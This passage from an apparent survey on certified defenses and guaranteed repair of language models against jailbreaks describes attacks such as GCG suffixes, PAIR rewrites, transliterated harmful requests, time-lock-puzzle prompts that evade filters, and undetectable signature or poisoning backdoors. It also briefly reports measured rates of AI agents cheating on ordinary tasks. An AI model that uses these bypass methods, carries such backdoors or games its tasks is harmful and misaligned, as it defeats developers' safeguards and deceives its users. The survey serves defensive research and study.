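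If the classifier misses the original request, deleting the added text doesn't help, so the certified detection rate equals the classifier's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. This was 92 percent on 520 prompts for a classifier built by prompting Llama 2, and 100 percent on 120 prompts for the DistilBERT version. The DistilBERT classifier was trained on other prompts from the same collection, so its detection rate on harmful requests in general is probably lower.

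Erase-and-check's guarantee also requires that the attacker keep every token of the harmful request and only add to it. If the attacker replaces "embezzle" with "skim", the original request is no longer among the shortened texts that the classifier checks. The classifier may still flag the new wording, but this isn't guaranteed.

Checking shortened versions of a prompt can make the system reject harmless prompts. For example, deleting the end of "How do people embezzle money, and how can an auditor catch them?" leaves "How do people embezzle money". If the classifier flags that, the system must also reject the full question. Each additional check also adds a chance of a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged each shortened text with an independent probability of 0.1 percent, 611 checks would lead to a false alarm 46 percent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and training on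 shortened harmless prompts reduced them. The DistilBERT version still accepted 98.3 percent of harmless prompts when it checked blocks of up to 30 tokens.

Erase-and-check could extend a guaranteed repair to longer prompts. Hsu and colleagues repaired classifiers based on DistilBERT, the same kind of model as the safety classifier. If an engineer repaired the safety classifier until it flagged every harmful prompt on her list, erase-and-check would guarantee that each prompt is also flagged when followed by any 20 tokens. The repair would have to add very few false alarms, since each one could cause erase-and-check to flag many longer prompts.

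### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of the gibberish endings found by GCG, an automated attack that searches for an ending that makes the model comply. Changing a tenth of the characters in such an ending usually breaks the attack. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, changes a share q of the characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. A harm oracle judges the responses, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority verdict.

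The certificate assumes that the ending is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters of the ending change and succeeds otherwise. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then the probability that at least k of the random changes fall in the ending. In one of Robey and colleagues' settings, the prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the ending. If SmoothLLM changes 16 characters and k is 8, one copy defeats the attack with a probability of about 78 percent. Five of ten copies are enough for the defense to succeed, and the probability that at least five defeat the attack is about 99 percent.

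Voting amplifies whatever the individual copies tend to do. If an attack were sturdy enough that only 30 percent of the copies defeated it, the vote would defeat it only 15 percent of the time. The engineer can't tell from the certificate which case she is in, because k is a property of an attack she hasn't seen yet.

In the tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent. An attack designed against a simplified version of the defense did no better. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, the automated jailbreak that rewrites the request in fluent language, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Running N copies of a prompt takes N times as much computation. The defense also affects ordinary use. With 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

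Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the instability assumption and found that it rarely holds. An attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and it levels off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, they fitted the success rate as 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of changed characters. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε.

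In their example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 5 percent at six characters, so k is 6. If SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character ending, the formula gives each copy at least a 93 percent chance of defeating the attack. With two copies, the probability of defeating it would be 99.5 percent, since the attack would succeed only if both copies failed. The fitted curve never falls below 1.3 percent, however, so no value of k supports an ε of 1 percent.

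A more serious difficulty is that the assumption concerns a single attack, while the curve averages over many. An average success rate of 5 percent could mean that every ending works on 5 percent of its altered copies, so voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one ending in 20 works on every copy, and voting does nothing against that one. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra advise measuring the curve again for each model and type of attack. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher, because a persuasive argument still works with a few typos.

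### Hiding tokens

A vote can also protect against replaced tokens without assuming that attacks are fragile. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide all but a few randomly chosen tokens of the user's prompt and record whether the model refuses. They repeat this many times and follow the majority. The attacker can change any of the user's tokens, but not the system prompt or the chat template.

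Replacing some tokens affects only the samples in which at least one of them is visible. If a share P of the samples shows none of the replaced tokens, the share of refusals can fall by at most 1 − P, and the share of compliant responses can rise by at most as much. Refusals are therefore guaranteed to remain the majority if their share exceeds that of compliant responses by more than 2(1 − P).

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and each sample shows five. For one replaced token, P is 0.75, so refusal must lead by more than 50 percentage points, meaning the model must refuse in more than 75 percent of the samples. For two replaced tokens, it must refuse in about 95 percent. For three, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The largest possible region therefore contains about 4.7 × 10¹¹ of the 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token texts. Showing fewer tokens enlarges the region but makes it harder for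 the model to tell what the user wants, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts.

Their paper states a weaker condition, a lead of more than 1 − 2P, which isn't sufficient. Suppose each sample shows ten of the 20 tokens, and the model refuses in 60 percent of the samples, including all those that show the word "embezzle". For one replaced token, P is 0.5, so the stated condition requires only a lead above zero, and refusal leads by 20 points. But "embezzle" is visible in half of the samples, so replacing it could remove the refusals in all of them and leave the model refusing in only 10 percent of samples. The certified radii need to be recalculated with the stricter condition. The test results don't depend on either condition. In those tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent.

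### Failure rates over a distribution of prompts

Erase-and-check gives a worst-case certificate, which holds for every text in the region. A statistical certificate bounds how often the model fails on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. In one example, each node of a graph is a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation in which each question leads naturally to the next.

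The program draws many conversations independently, counts the failures and calculates an interval for the true failure rate. If 30 of 100 conversations fail, the standard 95 percent interval runs from 21 to 40 percent. The method needs only the model's responses, so it works for models of any size, including those whose weights are secret. The region can also contain whole conversations or images, which the token-based certificates don't cover.

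Such a certificate can also establish that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues showed with 95 percent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24 percent of the time on a distribution of adversarial prompts. They also found that at most 10 percent of an image-reading model's driving advice was safe in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

Even a low failure rate can leave many jailbreaks for an attacker, who needs only one. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, about 1,000 of the million texts with one replaced token would be jailbreaks.

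Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments", because proofs that examine the weights don't scale to modern models. This is slightly overstated, since erase-and-check gives a worst-case guarantee without examining the weights. But erase-and-check relies on one simple operation, deletion. For regions that no similar method covers, a worst-case certificate requires a proof about the network itself.

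### Worst-case proofs inside a transformer

The most complete proofs concern tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with a single attention layer to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across 151 models. This was not feasible for inputs longer than four numbers.

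Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. The models pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. One proof that uses part of this structure takes about four million times less computation and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. More compact proofs guarantee about 60 to 70 percent, and some guarantee almost nothing. The guarantees weaken because nobody can explain some small parts of the network. A proof has to allow for the most damage each part could do, and these worst cases compound from one component to the next, even though the parts actually have little effect.

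For larger networks, verifiers restrict the region instead. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) verifies classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. The region is a ball around the embedding of one word, with all other words fixed. Attention is the main obstacle because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. A verifier encloses each product between two planes, much as it encloses other nonlinear units between two straight lines.

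Suppose q lies between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4. The planes 4q + k − 4 and 2q + 3k − 6 both bound the product qk from above. At q = 3 and k = 2, the product is 6, and the first plane gives 10 while the second gives exactly 6. At q = 1 and k = 4, the product is 4, and the first plane gives exactly 4 while the second gives 8. The earlier method always uses the first plane. Liu and colleagues search for the best mixture of the two for every product in the network.

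This produced certified radii up to 3.6 times as large for classifiers with six layers. Finding the largest radius took an average of 16 minutes for one set of reviews, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, but describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". They measure success by the radius, so a larger ball counts as progress even if it contains no other word.

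BERT itself has more layers, and WARP's certificate for it covers only the last two.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, November 2026) explains part of the difficulty. It analyzes a single attention head, the component that computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it reads. The weights come from products between a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each token. If the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

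But the problem becomes tractable if each position has a list of permitted tokens. Once the query is fixed, each token contributes its own term to the average, so an algorithm can select the worst option at each position instead of trying all combinations. This suits text, where the real alternatives are tokens anyway. It doesn't solve the problem for a whole model, because each vector depends on a single token only in the first layer. In later layers, every vector mixes information from many tokens, so replacing one token changes several vectors.

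Ataei tested a second method, which gives bounds instead of exact answers, on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times as tight as those of a standard verifier. Each bound applies to a single head, so bounding the whole model would require combining them across 12 layers.

### Regions defined by meaning

The engineer wants a region that contains every text asking how to embezzle money, but that region has no formal boundary. She could build part of it from synonym lists, as in the table above, but these keep the original word order and miss the request to "skim cash". She could ask another language model whether two texts mean the same thing, but the certificate would then inherit that model's mistakes, just as it inherits those of a harm oracle.

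The region would also have to include other ways of writing the same words. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English with versions that keep the meaning but change the script or spelling. One version uses ITRANS, which writes Hindi in Latin letters by a fixed rule. Anyone can convert the text back exactly, but a model receives completely different tokens for the two versions.

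Ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters refused 92.5 percent of the harmful requests when they were written in the usual Hindi script, but only 31.8 percent when they were written in ITRANS. The models could often understand the rewritten requests. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of an ITRANS request from four similar options 96.5 percent of the time, but refused only 14 percent of the same requests. In most cases where the models stopped refusing, they produced irrelevant text instead of harmful advice. Only 1 percent of all responses in the study contained specific harmful content, so the low refusal rates overstate the danger for these models.

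The finding means that two prompts don't fall in the same certified region just because the model understands them as the same request. If the model refuses one and not the other, their hidden states differ, so a margin proved for the first doesn't cover the second.

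## The objection that attackers move outside the certified region

An attacker who gets a refusal at a repaired prompt can try a different prompt. The main objection to using guaranteed repair against jailbreaks starts from this fact and has four premises:

1. The certified region contains only a small part of all possible prompts.
2. Some prompts outside the region get the same harmful advice from the model.
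3. Attackers can find such prompts cheaply.
4. The repair changes little outside the region.

If all four are true, a repair doesn't stop attackers and only makes them use other prompts.

### The size of the region

Certified regions for text are tiny compared with the set of all prompts, as the counts in the last section show, but their size alone is little evidence that repair will fail. If a model gave harmful advice on exactly ten prompts, repairing those ten would fix the problem, even though they are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

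Attackers also can't leave the certified region when a guarantee covers every input, as with a token ban or a program that blocks unapproved payments. But these guarantees concern wording or actions, and the objection is about repairs meant to stop a model from giving harmful advice. For those repairs, the objection depends on whether failures remain outside the region.

### Rare behaviors and longer prompts

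*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that some models must remain open to attack. It treats a model as a mixture of two text generators. The one that behaves badly assigns probability P₋(s) to a text s, and the one that behaves well assigns it P₊(s). Before anyone enters a prompt, the bad generator has weight α and the good one has weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α very small.

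A prompt shifts these weights. After a prompt s, the odds in favor of the bad generator are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely to come from the bad generator as from the good one. The odds rise to about 1 in 10,000 after one sentence, 1 in 100 after two, and 1 to 1 after three.

The theorem makes two assumptions. Whatever the prompt, the bad generator's next sentence has an average score of at most γ, a negative number on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). And each sentence that the bad generator writes raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average. Then, for any small ε, a prompt of

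(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives an attack prompt of 1.2 to 7.2 sentences. Making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer would add only 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. A larger β shortens the prompt, and β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may help the attacker in this respect.

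These estimates are rough. Nobody can extract the bad generator from a real model, so the experiments substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. They also tested disagreeable and anti-immigrant statements, not harmful advice. The theorem covers only the next sentence.

The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed while the model runs. This is also true of a repaired model, because the repair happens earlier and gives the model new values of α and β. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 0 to a finite logit, so an edit to the output head makes harmful text rarer but not impossible. For the theorem to apply, the model must also contain a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and it is unknown whether repaired models do.

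A point guarantee is compatible with the theorem, since the harmful prompt can be one that the guarantee doesn't cover. A global guarantee that harmful text is very unlikely after any prompt would contradict the theorem's assumption that the model gives every text at least α times the probability that the bad generator gives it. Over a long enough series of harmful sentences, the guaranteed limit would fall below that minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out global guarantees, but it does mean that an engineer can't infer one from a low rate of harmful responses to ordinary prompts.

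### Filters and time-lock puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. The result applies to filters that run much faster than the model and don't have full access to its weights, even if developers can query the model while training the filter. They construct a language model and a method of writing prompts that make it produce harmful output, and they prove that no such filter can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

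The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to solve. The classic example uses repeated squaring. In a small version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, to get 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses a number too large to factor and many more squarings, and cryptographers believe that nobody can take the shortcut without the factors.

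The construction hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. To make the prompt look harmless, the construction starts with a program that writes harmless prompts by choosing words at random, and replaces the random choices with ones that encode the puzzle. This works only if the harmless prompts vary a lot, because otherwise there would be too few choices to encode the puzzle.

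The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. They also prove a similar result for filters that check responses, including filters slower than the model, but they construct a definition of harm for that proof.

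The theorem covers only filters outside a model's "architecture and weights", so it doesn't apply to a guaranteed repair, which changes the weights. An edit to the output head acts on a hidden state that the model has used its full computation to produce, so the model may already have solved the puzzle. But a repair might still not work, because the engineer would have to find the failing prompts, which look like ordinary ones. And if she repairs a small safety classifier that reads prompts, as suggested for erase-and-check, the theorem does apply, because the repaired classifier is still a fast filter.

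Neither theorem proves much about a particular chatbot. People keep finding new harmful prompts, which is better evidence that some remain outside certified regions.

### What attacks achieve and what they cost

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough test of published defenses, covering 12 of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads, such as an email.

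| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% to over 90% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 76% or more |

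The defenses that train on attacks are the most similar to guaranteed repair, because they also change the weights to correct known failures. The reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2 percent for a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attack raised it to 96 percent. But none of the 12 defenses was a guaranteed repair, and nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on a repaired language model.

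These results don't show that attacks take little computing or effort. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources and write that they aren't studying how hard each defense is to break. They also drew on a lot of skilled human effort by holding a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

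The cost of jailbreaking varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each below $300, and the estimate for the weakest of Grok's three subject areas was $24.

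The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a model that took testers about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects.

This may explain why another study found attacks on the best models easier than FAR.AI did. In *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4 8 models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), ran automated attacks on two Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. A panel of three other models confirmed each success. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8, and the highest rate for Fable 5 was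 6.1 percent. The successful attacks needed one or two rounds of refinement by another model and no human expert. Another possible reason for the difference is that a single harmful response is easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

The security company Gray Swan, which pays people to attack models, reports more recent results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the company's November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 330 attempts to succeed against the first model and nine against the second. The tracker also reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and that only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded.

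The premise that attackers can easily find working prompts is therefore true for many models and most subjects, but doubtful for the best-protected subjects in the best-protected models, where success takes money, skill or many attempts. These figures describe complete systems with all their safeguards. The money and effort needed to attack a model that relied on one repair would probably be closer to the low end.

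### Gains that no proof covers

The objection's last premise, taken literally, is false, because repairs often change a great deal outside their certified regions. WARP's gains on unseen attacks were almost entirely on inputs its certificate did not cover, and FORGE reduced bias on prompts it had never processed.

However, both tests used fixed sets of inputs. An adaptive attacker would study the repaired model and look for inputs on which it still fails. MetaSecAlign shows how much results against such an attacker can differ from results on fixed inputs. The objection also works with the weaker premise that enough failures remain for a persistent attacker to find one.

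Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of the prompts that people send, and a repair reduces this to 0.3 percent. Ordinary users would see 3,000 failures in a million prompts instead of 10,000, a 70 percent reduction. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at the same failure rates would still have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 99.996 percent.

A guarantee would help if it covered every prompt an attacker might try, but most of those prompts are outside the certified region. So a single repair won't stop a determined attacker. The engineer can respond by repairing the new failures the attacker finds.

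### Repairing the model after each attack

Boetius, Leue and Sutter study repeated repair in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023). A counterexample is an input in X on which the network violates the specification. The engineer repairs the network on the counterexamples she has, searches X for another one, adds it to the list and repairs again. The loop ends when a verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. Developers do something similar when they patch a chatbot, let testers attack it and patch it again.

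Boetius and colleagues show that the loop may never end. If it does end, the repair satisfies the specification on all of X, and no small adjustment would improve it by the engineer's chosen measure.

| What the engineer repairs | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| A linear model, with a linear specification on a bounded region | Yes |
| A single neuron, with a linear specification on a box of inputs | Yes |
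| A neural network, with a bounded set of inputs | Unknown |
| A neural network, with an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any of these, if the search can return any counterexample | No |

In the linear case, the worst counterexample is always at a corner of the region. A region has finitely many corners, so the repair loop eventually runs out of corners to check. In a deep network, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair.

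The last row is the most relevant to jailbreaks, and a simple example proves it. A model with one adjustable number θ takes an input x and returns θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The engineer wants the smallest θ that works, which is 1. She starts with θ = 0. If the search returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, she sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. If it instead returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continues toward 1/2 in ever smaller steps, she raises θ each time just enough to fix the latest counterexample. Each repair succeeds, but θ stays below 1/2, so the model still fails on more than half of the inputs.

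People who attack chatbots report whatever prompts they find, which are rarely the worst in any mathematical sense. Each repair based on these reports might fix only the latest prompt and a few similar ones.

For language models, the loop must eventually end as long as the solver can still satisfy all the constraints. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each round fixes at least one more without undoing earlier fixes. But this could take as many rounds as there are failing prompts, which may be far too many to run.

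In practice, the loop often ends quickly for small networks. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for digit recognition and aircraft control, among others. On the larger networks, stopping each search at the first counterexample usually finished the repair sooner than searching for the worst one, although it often took more rounds. The infinite sequence in the example is a worst case that didn't occur in these experiments.

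A more serious problem for chatbots is that nobody has a verifier that could end the loop. Testers and attack programs can find counterexamples, but they can't prove that none are left. If a month of attacks finds nothing, the model may be robust or the attacks may be too weak. The repairs may also do more damage as the list of counterexamples grows, which happened in the WARP experiments.

Repeated repair is still likely to work better than a single repair. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers gained little from training on a fixed set of attacks. They became meaningfully more robust when the training generated new attacks against the current version of the model, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. For language models, FAR.AI's tests already supply new attacks by automatically running thousands of plausible jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that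 developers could scale this to millions and easily patch the vulnerabilities found. It adds that a model can pass these tests without being secure, because the tests omit some attack methods and some kinds of harm.

### Raising the cost of an attack

One reply to the objection is that a safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. Many have little time, money or skill and give up if their first few attempts fail.

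Safeguards in general have made attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks in every system tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A British government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

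Whether guaranteed repair can have such an effect depends on how much it reduces failures outside its certified region. If an attacker's attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate. In the DistilBERT experiment on reviews, WARP lowered the failure rate on unseen attacks from 77.7 to 31.0 percent, so an attacker using attacks of the same kind would need about 2.5 times as many attempts. An increase from $24 to $14,000 is almost 600-fold, and to make attacks that much more expensive, a repair would have to block all but about one in 600 of the attempts that used to work. An adaptive attacker would need fewer attempts than this calculation gives.

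A complicated jailbreak can make a model less competent at the task, but this effect seems to be smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Performance on five benchmarks fell by an average of 33.1 percent in Haiku 4.5, a small model, but by only 7.7 percent in the much more capable Opus 4.6. The strongest attack evaded the safety classifiers almost every time and hardly reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making strong models less capable.

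Increasing the effort an attack takes therefore doesn't make its result less useful to the attacker. The industry seems to be starting to treat jailbreaks as a matter of degree. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use.

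This reply holds for safeguards that greatly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. It is unproven for guaranteed repair, because the only measured gains come from fixed test sets. It also depends on each attacker having to find their own jailbreak. If someone publishes one, everyone else can copy it without doing that work.

### Stopping known prompts from being reused

A point guarantee is most useful against attackers who copy known jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject area tested. The premise that attackers search for new prompts to get around a repair doesn't apply to people who copy existing ones.

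If an engineer put the copied prompt in the repair set, the proof would establish that the new model refuses it under the conditions described earlier (the same system prompt, greedy decoding and so on). But a universal jailbreak works with many different requests, and each combination is a separate prompt, so covering 1,000 harmful requests would require 1,000 prompts in the repair set. The guarantee would not cover the same jailbreak combined with any other request, or a copy of a repaired prompt with a comma missing.

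A program that compares each prompt with a list of known jailbreaks can also block every exact copy, without damaging the model. The repair has an advantage over the list only if it also works on slightly different versions, which the proof doesn't cover. AI4I's results suggest that leading developers can already stop most fixed attacks by other means.

So the reply holds, but it supports only a modest claim. A guaranteed repair can prevent a developer from releasing a new model that is still vulnerable to last year's jailbreak. But testing the new model on old jailbreaks before release would reveal the same problem, and ordinary fine-tuning might fix it.

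### Failures without an attacker

The objection is much weaker when nobody is trying to make the model fail. People who mention a demographic group in an ordinary sentence don't keep rewording the sentence to get a toxic continuation. A repaired model may still fail on some of their prompts, but the repair doesn't make those prompts more common.

Failures of this kind are a problem in current models. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Guaranteeing a repair for cheating would be difficult because an agent's inputs are long and varied, and cheating is as hard to define as harmful advice. Guaranteed repair is better suited to toxic continuations, which FORGE addresses.

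When there is no attacker, test results on prompts drawn at random from real traffic are good evidence, at least until people start using the model differently. The engineer can also estimate a statistical upper bound on the remaining failure rate, as in the earlier example with 3,000 prompts.

This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it mostly supports the repair, not the proof. Ordinary prompts are nearly as likely as jailbreaks to fall outside the certified region. The repair protects ordinary users there because it generalizes, and a method without a proof would protect them equally well if it generalized to the same prompts.

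The proof matters more when the region can include every input that will occur. A collision-avoidance network receives a few measurements, such as distances and speeds, so a region defined by a range for each measurement can cover every situation to which a safety rule applies. Some uses of language models come close to this. Suppose each of 500 buttons in a bank's app sends the model a fixed prompt in a new conversation. With greedy decoding and stable software, a point guarantee for those 500 prompts covers everything the buttons can send. The bank could also store 500 approved responses instead of using the model, so the repair is worthwhile mainly if the same model must also answer other questions.

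## Removing a harmful behavior, as opposed to suppressing it

The bank in the last example keeps its model on its own servers, so nobody outside can change the weights the guarantee covers. If the bank published the repaired model, anyone could download and edit a copy. How useful the repair would still be depends on what the engineer wanted to achieve.

| Aim | What a guarantee could cover | Who can get around it |
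|---|---|---|
| The behavior doesn't appear on given inputs | A list of prompts or a region around them | Anyone who sends a different prompt |
| It appears on no input | Wording, actions and some simple functions | Anyone who can change the model |
| Nobody who holds the weights can restore it | At most, that restoring it is as hard as teaching it to a model that never learned it | Anyone with enough data and computing |

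The repairs described so far suppress a behavior. The edit that makes a model answer "Sorry" to the embezzlement question leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers still compute what the model needs to give the advice. Suppressing the behavior on every possible prompt would be as good as removing it if users could reach the model only through prompts, but it isn't enough for an open-weight model.

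### What a download allows

Undoing an edit to the output head can take one line of code. Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for input and output, so the engineer has to repair a separate copy for the output head, and the original stays in the published file as the input matrix. A user can restore the old model by copying the original over the repaired output head. With other open models, anyone who downloaded an earlier version can keep using it, because nobody can recall it.

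The definition of guaranteed repair covers only the repaired network N′, but the user runs a different network, N″, which she made from N′. A guarantee against restoration would have to cover every N″ that someone could make with a stated amount of data and computing. If data and computing are unlimited, no such guarantee is possible, because the user can overwrite all the weights with those of another model. At most, one could prove that having N′ makes it no easier for her to get a model with the harmful behavior. None of the repair methods described so far comes with such a proof.

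### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone who buys a model may have the opposite problem. She holds the weights and wants to remove a harmful behavior, but she doesn't know what triggers it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model judges 90 percent of filings correctly, but the supplier has built in a backdoor. The model approves a tax evader's filing if he rewords his address in a particular way, perhaps as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", and the supplier can sell these rewordings.

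*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that a backdoor planted in a model can be impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction uses digital signatures, which are numbers computed from a message with a private key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but cryptographers believe nobody can forge one without the private key.

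The attacker adds a part to the network that reads certain small details of the input as a signature on the rest of the input. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output that the attacker wants. Otherwise it works normally. A tester who only sends inputs will practically never find a valid signature. Even obtaining an input with a valid signature doesn't help her make another, because each signature is valid only for its own input.

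Verification fails too. A sound verifier can't prove that no rewording changes the verdict, because some rewording does. To disprove this by example, the verifier would have to forge a signature.

A tester who reads the network's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. The paper's other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, provided that the model's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way.

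Attackers who can only tamper with training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, so the training run has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples from the same source, each marked as a trigger or not, can repeat the training and learn the rule about as well. If the backdoor misses 2 percent of triggers and fires on 1 percent of other inputs, the defender's version of the rule should be wrong on at most 2 percent of inputs. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

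Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance accuracy when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result concerns only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't give a defender a way to detect a backdoor or remove it, and if she has never seen a trigger, she has no examples to learn from. The result doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions because their attacker also controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. A company that trains its own model on text from the web is therefore in a better position than one that downloads weights from a stranger.

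### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that you can remove a harmful behavior without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. They query the suspect model on random inputs and use the results to work out the answer to the real question.

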